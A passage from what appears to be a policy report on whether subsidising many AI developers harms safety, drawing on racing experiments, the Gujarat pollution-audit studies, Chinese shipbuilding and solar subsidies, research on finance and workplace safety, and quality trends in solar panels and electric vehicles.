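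In this example, lawyers alone therefore do not cancel the advantage of having few developers. Regulatory capture could, because a regulator that answers to the industry might inspect every developer and penalize none. Small developers have less power to capture a national regulator, though a city that has invested in a small developer may lobby on its behalf.

Vipra and Korinek expect only a few developers at the frontier but intense competition behind it. They recommend holding the leaders to high safety standards, much as governments regulate public utilities, while keeping the market open to newcomers. Most developers that rely on vouchers operate behind the frontier. Each additional small developer there adds to the regulator's caseload but does little to reduce the largest firms' political power, unless it grows into a serious rival.

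## Experiments on racing and on inspection

The formal models of racing and inspection assume that people respond to incentives in particular ways. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions in experiments that involved no AI developers, only volunteers in a simplified AI race and auditors and factories in India.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han matched strangers online in pairs. Each player ran an imaginary company, and in every round both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took the company forward 1 step and an Unsafe move took it forward 1.5. Each player also earned 1 unit of money if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. A race lasted nine rounds on average, and the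 player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which was split if the players tied.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe a third of the time had a 20% chance of a setback.

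Under these rules, a single Unsafe move could greatly increase a player's expected earnings. Two players who both chose Safe for nine rounds would tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win by half a step and could expect about 103 units with a maximum risk of 60%, or about 99 with a maximum of 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it did not.

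| Maximum risk of a setback | Participants | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but this result is weaker evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han added the group after seeing how the others behaved, and its members came from a different mix of countries. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that account for nationality and for the influence paired players have on each other.

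They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs for other patterns. Such exploratory findings need more caution than a successful prediction, since testing many possible patterns can turn up some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. But the size of this effect is uncertain. In another regression, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

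The evidence that falling behind makes players reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 26% lower for each extra step of lead. This difference was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. But players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose it again the further ahead they were.

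All companies in this game also moved at the same speed for a given choice, so a player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the opponent, whereas a start-up usually falls behind because it has less compute or fewer engineers. And since only winners (or tied players) could suffer a setback, a player who was far behind had little to lose by taking risks, much as in Armstrong's race.

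The experiment therefore supports one part of the racing argument, that a careless rival can make a developer more careless. It can't show whether more developers would lead to less safety work, because every race had exactly two players. It also can't show the effect of being poor, because no player had a budget to divide between speed and safety.

### Contests with more players

Economists have run many experiments that vary the number of rivals, but the players choose how hard to compete, not how safe to be. In a common design, each player buys tickets in a lottery for a prize. If the prize is worth 100, the Nash equilibrium is for each player to spend 25 with two players, about 19 with four and about 10 with nine. Each player spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises from 50 to 75 to about 89.

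Real players tend to spend more than this, sometimes more in total than the prize is worth. They tend to overspend by more when there are more players or when budgets are larger, although some evidence suggests that overspending falls again once budgets get very large. If people in a crowded field compete harder than theory predicts, models such as Polborn's, in which each extra rival weakens the incentive to cut corners, could be too optimistic.

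The effect of adding competitors also depends on luck. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* presents a theory, supported by laboratory and field experiments, in which adding contestants can make each one try harder or less hard. They try harder if very good luck is common, because a large field will then contain several lucky contestants and effort will decide between them. If very good luck is rare, whoever gets it will probably win anyway, so contestants have less reason to try hard. AI research could fit either description, depending on how often a developer happens to find a large improvement that its rivals miss.

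Weak contestants may give up. *Grading on a Curve, and other Effects of Group Size* (Andreoni and Brownback, 2014) compared contests in which two people competed for one prize with contests in which 20 people competed for ten. Half the contestants won in both cases, but low-skilled contestants put in less effort in the larger contests. A weak AI developer might likewise stop trying to reach the frontier, which would reduce the pressure on it to hurry. But it could also put less effort into everything, including safety.

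A direct test of the worry about subsidies would combine the two kinds of experiment. Players would race in groups of two, five or ten, some with much less money than others, and would have to pay for safety and speed from the same budget. No published experiment seems to have done this.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The evidence on oversight is stronger because it comes from real firms. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India, is responsible for about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the regulator.

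*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year study of 473 of these plants. About half kept the old system, in which each plant chose and paid its own auditor. To check the auditors' honesty, the researchers had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places.

Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84% of readings were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. For particles in smoke, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of doing one properly, so some auditors probably never took all the measurements.

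Under the old system, auditors needed technical qualifications, had to give up a client after three years and could lose their license for false reports. These sensible rules did little good while a plant could shop around for a lenient auditor and the regulator rarely checked the results.

For the other plants, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant.
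- The engineering colleges rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' readings earned more.

The share of readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit fell from 29% to 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules. This is good evidence that the incentives changed the reports.

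The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

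The dirtiest plants had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator acted against a plant up to 1.5 times over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time. For plants more than ten times over, it did so more than 70% of the time. Honest reports would probably have achieved much less if the regulator had never punished anyone.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. Gujarat later adopted random assignment and central payment for all its private pollution audits, according to a grant report on Grantome.

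### Twice as many inspections

The same researchers also tested whether the regulator simply needed to visit plants more often. Gujarat had too few qualified inspectors for its many polluting plants, according to J-PAL's project summary, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. In a paper with the same title, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report assigning half of 960 plants enough extra inspections to roughly double the usual rate. Each of these plants was guaranteed one extra visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an expected total of about three extra visits.

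The extra visits improved compliance only slightly and, according to the supplement to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, did not drive more plants out of business. A letter reminding plants of their legal duties also had no significant effect.

One reason is that the researchers allocated the extra visits at random, while the regulator normally chose its targets. It inspected half the plants less than once a year but might make ten visits a year to those it expected to pollute most. The random visits therefore found fewer extreme violators. Using a model fitted to the results, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

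Another reason is that a visit often had no consequences. Across the steps of each case, officials left plants alone about 83% of the time, and roughly 70% of the time even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit. This fits an older survey, *Inspections and emissions in India*, in which Pargal, Mani and Huq (1997) found little effect of formal inspections on plants' emissions and suggested that weak enforcement and low penalties might be to blame. They also found that larger plants tended to be cleaner, although that comparison alone can't show that size or wealth was the cause.

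This experiment weakens the claim that a heavy caseload is the main obstacle to good oversight. Doubling inspections is similar to halving the number of plants per inspector, and it made little difference. The experiment also supports Lando and Shavell's case for concentrating inspections on some firms, though choosing the right ones is hard. The Gujarat regulator had years of records, but the researchers concluded that it still had poor information about who was polluting. An AI regulator would know even less about a new start-up.

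### From smoke to AI models

The finding about auditors probably applies best to AI, because it depends more on a conflict of interest than on anything specific to pollution. An evaluator that an AI developer chooses and pays has a similar reason to be lenient. Having many clients doesn't remove the problem, since Gujarat's auditors had hundreds of plants to work for and still gave most of them good reports. The danger may be greatest with developers short of money, which would be tempted to buy the cheapest audit.

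Subsidies offer a simple way to copy the reform. A city that pays half of a start-up's computing bill could withhold a small part of the voucher and use it to pay a randomly assigned evaluator. The start-up could not then openly reward an evaluator for a favorable report. The scheme would need enough qualified evaluators. Gujarat had more willing auditors than the experiment needed, but people who can test an AI model for dangerous abilities are much harder to find than people who can sample wastewater.

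Rechecking is in some ways easier for AI. An inspector can use a public chatbot as an ordinary customer, without traveling or warning the developer, and can download an open-weight model and test the same version as the first evaluator. In Gujarat, plants knew the dates of their audits and could run their filters harder on those days. A developer could similarly submit a model for testing that is more cautious than the one it sells, and an unannounced check would be a good way to catch this. Models that a developer uses only internally are harder to check because the evaluator needs the developer's cooperation.

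Knowing what to measure is harder. The amount of a chemical in wastewater is part of the harm, so an accurate reading gives the regulator most of the information it needs, whereas a test score for an AI model is only indirect evidence of the harm the model could cause. An honest evaluator could report that a model refused 99 out of 100 requests for help with a cyberattack, and the model might still comply with a request worded in a way nobody had tried. Random assignment and central payment would make such a report more trustworthy but would not improve the test.

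The accuracy bonus could even be harmful in AI. Paying auditors for agreement makes sense when they sample the same pipe, because competent auditors should get similar readings. Competent red teams, however, may find completely different weaknesses in the same model, so paying them for agreement would give them good reason to run only standard tests and leave out the unusual attacks most likely to find something new. A regulator could instead reward evaluators for reporting serious flaws that others can reproduce, though the Gujarat experiment did not test that kind of payment.

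## Statistical studies of subsidies, entry and spending on safety

Economists have studied whether subsidies create too many firms and whether firms short of money neglect safety, but rarely both together. Researchers who study subsidies count firms, patents and profits, but seldom accidents. Those who study safety mostly examine established companies, so there is little evidence about newcomers that a city paid to attract.

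### Subsidized shipyards

At the start of this century, China built less than a tenth of the world's ships. The national plan for 2006–2010 made shipbuilding a strategic industry, twelve provinces gave it similar status, and by 2009 China was the world's largest shipbuilder. More than 30 new Chinese shipyards opened each year during the boom, compared with one or two a year in Japan and in South Korea.

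Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*, estimated how many of the Chinese yards would have opened anyway. They had records of orders and deliveries for 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards between 1998 and 2014, along with the Chinese yards' accounts. They had no record of the subsidies, so they inferred them from the yards' behavior. If firms began to open yards as though doing so had become much cheaper, and ship prices and other known factors could not explain the change, they treated the difference as a subsidy. They then simulated the industry without it. (This method could mistake a wave of over-optimism among founders for a subsidy.)

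They estimate that 143 yards entered between 2006 and 2013 with the subsidies and that only 64 would have entered without them. The subsidies also kept some weak yards open, since 38 closed instead of 43. This is strong evidence that subsidies can create firms, at least when they are very large. The subsidies came to 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), nearly half of the industry's revenue over the same period. Help with opening a yard accounted for 431 billion yuan of this, or about 3 billion per entrant, which is 300 times Shenzhen's yearly maximum for a compute voucher. But a shipyard costs far more than an AI start-up. The help covered between 51% and 64% of the cost of opening a yard in the main shipbuilding provinces, close to the 50% to 60% that Shenzhen takes off a computing bill, though computing is only one of a developer's costs.

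Barwick and colleagues distinguish three kinds of subsidy:

| Kind of subsidy | Examples | Total (billion yuan) | Share received by the more efficient half of firms | Extra industry profit per 100 yuan, if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, faster licensing | 431 | 49% | 32 yuan |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit, loans to ship buyers | 156 | 82% | 50 yuan |
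| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, tax breaks on equipment | 37 | 68% | 74 yuan |

Entry subsidies did worst because they mainly attracted small, high-cost yards that could not have made a profit without help. Production subsidies, such as cheap steel, went mostly to better firms because a yard must already be building ships to benefit much from them. Together, the three kinds of subsidy returned only 18 yuan of profit per 100 yuan spent. Each made the others less effective, because the production and investment subsidies gave even more inefficient firms a reason to enter and stay.

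Subsidies added firms to the shipbuilding industry and left many of them with little income. The industry's Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, fell from 1,200 in 2004, about what eight equal-sized firms would produce, to under 500 in 2013, equivalent to more than 20. When orders collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis, 74% of newcomers were idle, against 56% of yards that existed before 2005. The extra supply also lowered the price of bulk carriers, which carry goods such as grain and coal, by about 17% from 2009.

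Most compute vouchers resemble production subsidies, since a developer must already be spending money to receive one. Shenzhen's larger discount for firms under a year old and the free offices in Guangzhou and Shanghai are closer to entry subsidies. If AI is like shipbuilding, the larger discount and free offices are the benefits most likely to attract weak developers.

In 2009, China stopped accepting applications for new shipyards. In 2013, it introduced a "White List" of firms that met an industry standard and would get priority for subsidies and bank loans. Barwick and colleagues simulated the industry to 2050 to see how much such a list could help. Supporting only the 56 most profitable yards returned 71 yuan for every 100 spent, compared with 37 when every yard received support. But choosing the right firms was hard, even with years of accounts to go on. Only 31 of those 56 yards were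 among the 56 firms the researchers could identify on the government's first list, which favored state-owned companies.

The same amount of production and investment support returned 38 yuan per 100 spent during the boom and 70 during the slump, when yards had spare capacity and fewer inefficient firms were operating. China spent 90% of its subsidies in the boom years. Local governments are likewise subsidizing AI developers during a boom.

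Barwick and colleagues roughly estimate that the additional ships made freight cheaper and raised China's trade by about 5%, or $144 billion a year, so low profits do not prove that the policy failed.

### Solar subsidies that paid off

Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Ray of Hope?*, reached a much more favorable conclusion about solar panel subsidies. They used local regulations to identify 78 city subsidies, which covered 43 of China's 358 cities by 2020. They also tracked 1,718 solar manufacturers.

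Cities with promising solar firms may be more likely to subsidize them, so a simple comparison of cities would be misleading. The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences. For the cities that adopted a subsidy in a given year, they constructed a weighted mix of cities that never did, choosing the weights so that the mix had followed the same trend before the subsidy. The estimated effect is any gap that opened afterward. The estimate can still be wrong if something else happened in the subsidized cities at the same time.

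Patents by solar firms rose by 64% in subsidized cities, from about 13 to 21 a year in an average city. The effect lasted at least 13 years. Weighting the patents by how often later ones cited them gave similar results, so firms were not just filing worthless patents to please officials. The number of solar firms rose by about 21%, or 0.6 firms in an average city. Production subsidies had a larger effect on firm numbers, while subsidies for installing panels had almost none.

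Revenue grew much more than the number of firms, so the average firm became larger. This is evidence against the idea that subsidized entry must leave each firm with less money, although a firm's revenue can grow while its profit disappears.

Some of a city's gains could have come at the expense of firms elsewhere, so Banares-Sanchez and colleagues modeled the whole country. In their model, the subsidies explain 38% of the growth in the industry's revenue and half of the fall in prices. They estimate the benefit to Chinese citizens at $1.65 per dollar of subsidy, excluding climate benefits.

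The contrast with shipbuilding is partly due to which gains the studies count. Barwick and colleagues' main measure is producers' profit, so a fall in prices counts as a loss. Banares-Sanchez and colleagues include the gains to Chinese energy users, who benefit from lower prices. Adding Chinese shipowners' gains to the shipbuilding figures would raise the return only from 18 to 24 yuan per 100, because foreigners bought most of the ships.

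The technologies also differ. Barwick and colleagues found no sign that shipyards became cheaper to run as they or their neighbors gained experience. Solar firms, however, tended to produce more when other solar firms nearby innovated. AI is more like solar, since Chinese developers build on one another's published models. Subsidizing many AI developers could therefore benefit the public by more than it costs and still be bad for safety work, because the low prices that help customers also leave developers with less money to spend on it.

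### Why cities choose the same industries

Chinese cities often copy one another's policies. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through 3.7 million government documents. According to the University of Marburg's *The Consequences of Policy Centralization in China* (2025), about 80% of the policies began with local governments, and 68% of those spread, reaching an average of four other places within three years.

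Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, studied whether cities benefit from copying each other's industrial policies. They used large language models to find about 770,000 industrial policies in 3 million documents from 2000 to 2022, and recorded which industries each city supported. Cities in the same province increasingly supported the same industries. The researchers ranked cities by how early they had begun to support each industry. Firms in the pioneering cities had higher revenue and profit when the city supported their industry. In cities that joined late, the gains were smaller or negative, and new firms had less capital.

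Late adopters may do worse because the market is already crowded, but they also seem to choose less wisely. They were less likely to pick industries where they were already strong, and they relied more on simple tools such as cash and cheap land than on research support. Fang and colleagues call their findings descriptive, because cities that join late may differ from pioneers in ways that would hurt their firms anyway. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution in the smaller cities that now offer AI subsidies.

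Local taxes help explain why officials copy an industry that already has too many firms. Suppose a new factory would add 100 million yuan a year to its city's output but push down prices, costing factories elsewhere 150 million. The country would lose 50 million yuan a year, but the city would still gain the output, jobs and tax revenue.

Officials' careers add to the incentive, because their superiors compare them with officials in other cities of the same province, partly on economic growth. A neighboring city's loss can therefore improve a mayor's relative standing. Barwick and colleagues note that promotions often depend on output and revenue targets. Officials can get closer to such targets by supporting an unprofitable firm, but not by supporting safety work.

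Ambitious officials also have reason to follow their superiors' preferences. Fang and colleagues found that in provinces where more cities competed, cities followed higher levels of government more closely in choosing which industries to target. Officials who move to a new post tend to target the same industries there as in their old city.

Revenue from land once relieved some of this pressure. Chen argues that the property crash took away local governments' main source of growth and revenue while leaving them with large debts, so they turned to subsidizing industry. AI, electric vehicles and wind power received some of the heaviest support. Chen also describes shell companies that used other firms' export figures to claim subsidies and then closed, while officials who wanted better export numbers ignored the practice. Similar shell companies in AI would inflate the count of developers without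 creating any dangerous models.

The central government has both criticized and encouraged this competition. Xie (2025), in *An Anatomy of Industrial Involution in China*, notes that the officials whom Xi rebuked in 2025 had rushed into emerging technologies at his own urging in 2023. An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading journal, blamed "flawed performance metrics" and local interference that keeps failing firms alive, according to Trivium China's *Qiushi article on involution and overcapacity hints at policy response* (2025). But Fang and colleagues found that cities have followed the central government's choice of industries more closely since 2013. Less rivalry between cities would therefore only partly reduce duplication if the central government kept giving them all the same instructions.

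### Debt, cash and accidents

A firm that is short of money may cut spending on safety first because the savings are immediate and the consequences may never come. This is hard to study because bad managers can cause both losses and accidents, and if they do, giving the firm more money would not make it safer.

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Rose studied 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially if they were smaller. Rose adjusted for differences in how the airlines operated, but this cannot fully remove the influence of management, which is hard to measure.

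Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) used better data for separating the two explanations. They matched US government records of workplace injuries from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 companies. Many workplaces appeared in more than one year, so the researchers could compare the same workplace across years as its parent company's finances changed. This removes the effect of any lasting trait, including consistently bad management.

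When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets, a typical amount of variation in the sample, injuries in the following year were about 5.6% higher. This is larger than earlier estimates of the effect of a government inspection that ended in a fine. Injuries were related to past debt but not to future debt, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. Workplaces whose companies had more cash or higher cash flow had fewer injuries than other workplaces, but this relationship disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw followed the same workplace over time, so it may have reflected better management or some other lasting difference.

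Management can also get worse in the same year that debt rises. To deal with this, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to how well anyone ran a factory:

- A 2004 law let US companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. Injuries fell at companies that had such profits, compared with similar workplaces at companies that had none.
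- In the 2007–2008 financial crisis, companies with a lot of debt about to fall due could not easily replace it. Their injuries rose compared with those at companies with less debt due.
- Rising oil prices brought more cash to companies that produced oil. Injuries fell at the same companies' workplaces outside the oil business.

The researchers estimate that a typical increase in cash flow, equal to about 15% of a company's assets, would reduce injuries by 8% to 12%. The three events affected mostly different companies, so no single hidden factor easily explains all the results. But each test has weaknesses. In the crisis test, injuries in the two groups were already following different trends before the crisis. The oil test covered only 150 workplaces at 19 oil-producing companies. When the researchers compared only workplaces in the same industry, the tax result was no longer statistically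 significant under one of their two methods.

Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, similarly found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more serious product recalls. They too used sudden industry-wide losses of cash to separate the effects of lack of money from those of bad management. Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety, because a careful company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. If companies short of money are slower to announce recalls, the true difference in safety could be larger than the recorded one.

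Pressure from lenders may be one reason. Loan contracts often include conditions, called covenants, such as minimum earnings, and a lender gains influence over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports more harm to workers after lenders intervened and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. An AI developer that depends on an impatient investor could face similar pressure, though many start-ups raise money by selling shares and have little debt.

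### When richer firms are less careful

Other studies have had different results. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations of US workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each company with itself over time, and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. Still, the result is plausible, because debt can force managers to run a company more efficiently, and a well-organized workplace may be safer.

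Another study of airlines casts doubt on a simple link between weak finances and accidents. Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The risk was highest when profits were close to the airline's target. Managers who can just reach a target by trimming costs may be more tempted to cut spending on safety than managers who will miss it anyway. An AI developer about to release a model or raise money could face the same temptation, however wealthy it is.

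Rich companies also set tight budgets for their sites. In 2005, an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. US investigators partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve, although BP as a whole could easily have afforded a new one.

The most useful evidence for judging subsidies comes from American metal mines. Higher metal prices give a mine more cash for safety, but they also make each hour of production more valuable, so stopping work to fix a hazard costs more. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses swings in world metal prices to test which effect is stronger. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules. But injuries fell when a mine received more cash without this added reason to increase production.

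This could help explain why a rich AI developer might neglect safety during a boom. It can afford more testing, but it would lose more sales from a month's delay. In a slump, it would lose less by waiting but might be unable to pay the testers.

### Whether a subsidy can pay for safety

A subsidy could relieve the shortage of money that leads firms to cut safety. Of the studies above, Cohn and Wardlaw's tax test comes closest to showing this. The government let companies keep more of their profits without requiring any safety work in return, and injuries fell modestly, by about 2.4% of the average injury rate. But these were established companies with profitable foreign operations, and the law did not pay anyone to enter a crowded industry.

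A subsidy for all developers has two opposing effects, because it gives each one money and also attracts competitors. If developers share a fixed amount of profit:

money per developer = total profit ÷ number of developers + subsidy per developer

Suppose five developers share 100 million yuan of yearly profit, or 20 million each, and the government offers 5 million to every developer. If one newcomer enters, each of the six has about 21.7 million yuan, so the original five are better off. If two enter, each developer has about 19.3 million, slightly less than before the subsidy. If five enter, each has 15 million. A price war would lower these figures by reducing total profit, while a growing market would raise them.

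The worry about subsidies therefore depends heavily on how many developers each yuan attracts. The shipbuilding subsidies more than doubled entry, while solar revenue grew faster than the number of firms. City vouchers probably attract few new developers that train large models from scratch, so for existing developers of such models the extra money may well matter more than the extra competition. Competition could matter relatively more among firms that retrain open-weight models, since a voucher covers more of their costs.

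The effect on safety also depends on the subsidy's design. A discount on compute makes it cheaper to train another model, and the mining results suggest that making production more attractive can draw effort away from safety. This effect would be weaker if developers could also use the discount for testing. A fixed cash grant doesn't favor training in this way. It changes nothing in Jensen and colleagues' formal model, but Cohn and Wardlaw's results suggest that real firms are often short of cash and would spend some of the grant on safety.

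AI developers might spend less of a subsidy on safety than factories do, because much of the harm from an AI model would fall on people outside the company. Workplace injuries cost the employer money through lost production, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw roughly estimate this cost at $99,000 per injury, yet companies short of cash still seem to let safety decline.

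A government can address this by making subsidies depend on safety work. Barwick and colleagues note that East Asian governments whose industrial policies are often regarded as successful withdrew support from firms that performed badly, while Latin American governments with less successful policies had no effective way to drop such firms. Those governments judged economic performance, but a government could apply the same rule to safety by ending an AI developer's subsidy if it failed to fix serious faults.

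Researchers could test how ordinary subsidies affect safety with data much like those already used for solar. They could compare cities that did and did not subsidize an industry, measuring injuries or product defects instead of patents. If they separated older firms from newcomers, they could also see whether subsidies made existing firms safer while attracting less careful ones.

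## What happened to quality and safety in solar, electric vehicles and steel

Chinese governments supported many producers of solar panels, electric vehicles and steel, and fierce price competition followed. Laboratory tests, recalls and government inspections provide some evidence that the products got worse in some ways and better in others, and that the worst faults did not always come from small or poor firms.

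### Solar panels

Many Chinese cities supported solar manufacturers in the 2000s with cheap land, loans and investment. Wuxi, near Shanghai, helped start Suntech, which grew into the world's largest panel maker. By 2011 the industry could make far more panels than it could sell, just as Germany and Italy were cutting their support for solar power. Panel prices fell by more than half in two years, and Suntech's main Chinese subsidiary went bankrupt in March 2013.

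In May 2013, The New York Times reported that the inspection firm SolarBuyer had found defect rates of 5.5% to 22% at 50 Chinese factories over the previous 18 months. Inspectors said even reputable makers had switched to cheaper, untested materials, and some well-known brands had subcontracted assembly to smaller factories. This suggests that price pressure affected large firms as well as small ones. But the audits all took place during the bust, so they can't show how many of the defects were new. The American company First Solar also had to spend more than $200 million to replace faulty panels it had made in 2008 and 2009, before the bust.

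The central government responded mainly by guaranteeing a price for solar electricity to create demand at home. In 2013 it also published minimum standards for manufacturers.

Investment recovered, and overcapacity returned. By 2024 the world's factories, most of them in China, could make nearly twice as many panels as customers were installing. Panels that sold for about 1.8 yuan per watt at the start of 2023 cost about 0.7 yuan by the end of 2024, and most of the big Chinese makers lost money. Prices fell partly because panels became more efficient and cheaper to make, and the city subsidies that Banares-Sanchez and colleagues studied contributed to those improvements.

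The best recent evidence on quality comes from Kiwa PVEL, a laboratory that tests solar panels for buyers. Its tests are harsher than ordinary certification tests. For example, a panel must survive 600 cycles of heat and cold instead of 200, and twice as many hours of damp heat. In 2021, about half of manufacturers had at least one failure. The share rose to 66% in 2024 and 83% in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Record 83% module test failure in Kiwa PVEL's 2025 Module Reliability Scorecard* (2025), and reached 87% in Kiwa PVEL's *The 2026 PV Module Reliability Scorecard* (2026).

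Manufacturers often sell several versions of a panel made from different materials, and the laboratory tests each version separately. The results are more mixed than the failures alone suggest:

| Result | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers with at least one failure | 83% | 87% |
| Versions with at least one failure | 59% | 61% |
| Versions that lost less than 2% of their power after heat and cold cycles | 71% | 83% |
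| Versions that failed the ultraviolet light test | 6% | 3% |

The share of manufacturers with a failure exaggerates the problem, because a manufacturer is counted even if only one of its versions has a failure. If 61% of versions have a failure, and failures are independent, a manufacturer that submits two versions has an 85% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.39 × 0.39). The share of versions with a failure is a better guide, and it rose by only two percentage points in 2026.

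Some solar panel failures seem to result from saving on materials. In tests that imitate snow and wind, 17.9% of large panels with frames thinner than 35 millimeters broke, compared with 6.9% of those with thicker frames. Balls of ice 45 millimeters wide broke 61% of panels with two thin sheets of glass and 7% of panels with thicker glass. When it announced the results, Kiwa PVEL (2026) warned that firms must combine cost cutting with consistent quality.

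Panels also fail for reasons other than thin materials. Those whose layers separated in damp heat mostly had a relatively thick encapsulant, the plastic that holds the layers together. pv magazine's *Module reliability scorecard reveals widespread quality risk* (2025) lists other causes of broken glass, including flaws in the glass and poor sealing of the frame.

Small firms cannot account for most of the trouble when 87% of manufacturers have had a failure. Nor do losses always lead to fragile panels. Jinko and Trina, two of the largest Chinese makers, both lost money in 2025 but remained on Kiwa PVEL's 2026 list of top performers, where they have the longest records of any firms. (A firm can be a top performer in one test and fail another, and it may submit better panels than the ones it mostly sells.)

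Weak standards probably contribute. Kiwa PVEL considers certification tests typically too lenient to catch problems that a change of materials can cause. It sells stricter tests, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but its sister organization PI Berlin reached a similar conclusion from its own work, according to PV Tech's *'Clear and concerning' rise in PV module defects*. A manufacturer can therefore obey the rules and still sell a panel that breaks in a hailstorm. However, the industry can fix faults once it knows about them. Erion-Lorico and Macpherson, in *Buyer beware*, point to progress in reducing a type of power loss caused by light and heat.

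Overstated power ratings are a smaller but common problem. In 2025 Fraunhofer ISE, a German research institute, reported that panels tested in its laboratory produced about 1.2% less power on average than their labels stated. A decade earlier, panels had tended to match or slightly exceed their labels. A homeowner would struggle to notice such a small difference, so a manufacturer under pressure can exaggerate slightly without losing many customers.

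In August 2025, six Chinese government agencies told solar firms to stop selling below cost and promised to act against poor quality control and false power ratings. Consolidation has been harder. In December 2025, leading producers of polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, set up a joint company to buy and close surplus factories. The next month, China's market regulator warned them that agreeing on output or prices could break antimonopoly law. So a government that wants fewer, healthier firms may have to let competitors cooperate in ways it would normally forbid.

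### Electric vehicles

China's central government subsidized electric car buyers and gave manufacturers tax breaks and loans. Local governments backed their own firms, such as NIO in Anhui, Xpeng in Guangdong and Li Auto in Beijing. Hundreds of manufacturers entered the market from the mid-2010s. After the shakeout that Chen describes, the consultancy AlixPartners still counted 129 brands, according to Ren's *Only 1 in 10 EV makers may hit 2030 profit goal*.

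Local governments sometimes rewarded companies that only appeared to be growing. In 2018 a company owned by the government of Changle, a county in Shandong, lent the carmaker Levdeo more than 1 billion yuan. Levdeo's owner later accused the county's party secretary of making the firm report output of 7 billion yuan when the true figure was 2.5 billion. The county cut off funding in 2023, and Levdeo went bankrupt.

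The Chinese car industry's profit margin fell from 7.8% in 2017 to 4.4% in 2025, according to Chen. Yicai's *崔东树：1-10月汽车行业利润率3.2%、收入增1.9%* (2026) puts it at 3.2% for the first ten months of 2026. September's margin of 1.4% was the lowest for any month on record, according to Yicai Global's *Profits Still Under Pressure in China's Auto Industry Amid Price Wars* (2026). These figures include gasoline cars, and the price war is only one cause of the decline. Cui Dongshu, head of the China Passenger Car Association, also blames the rising cost of metals and computer chips.

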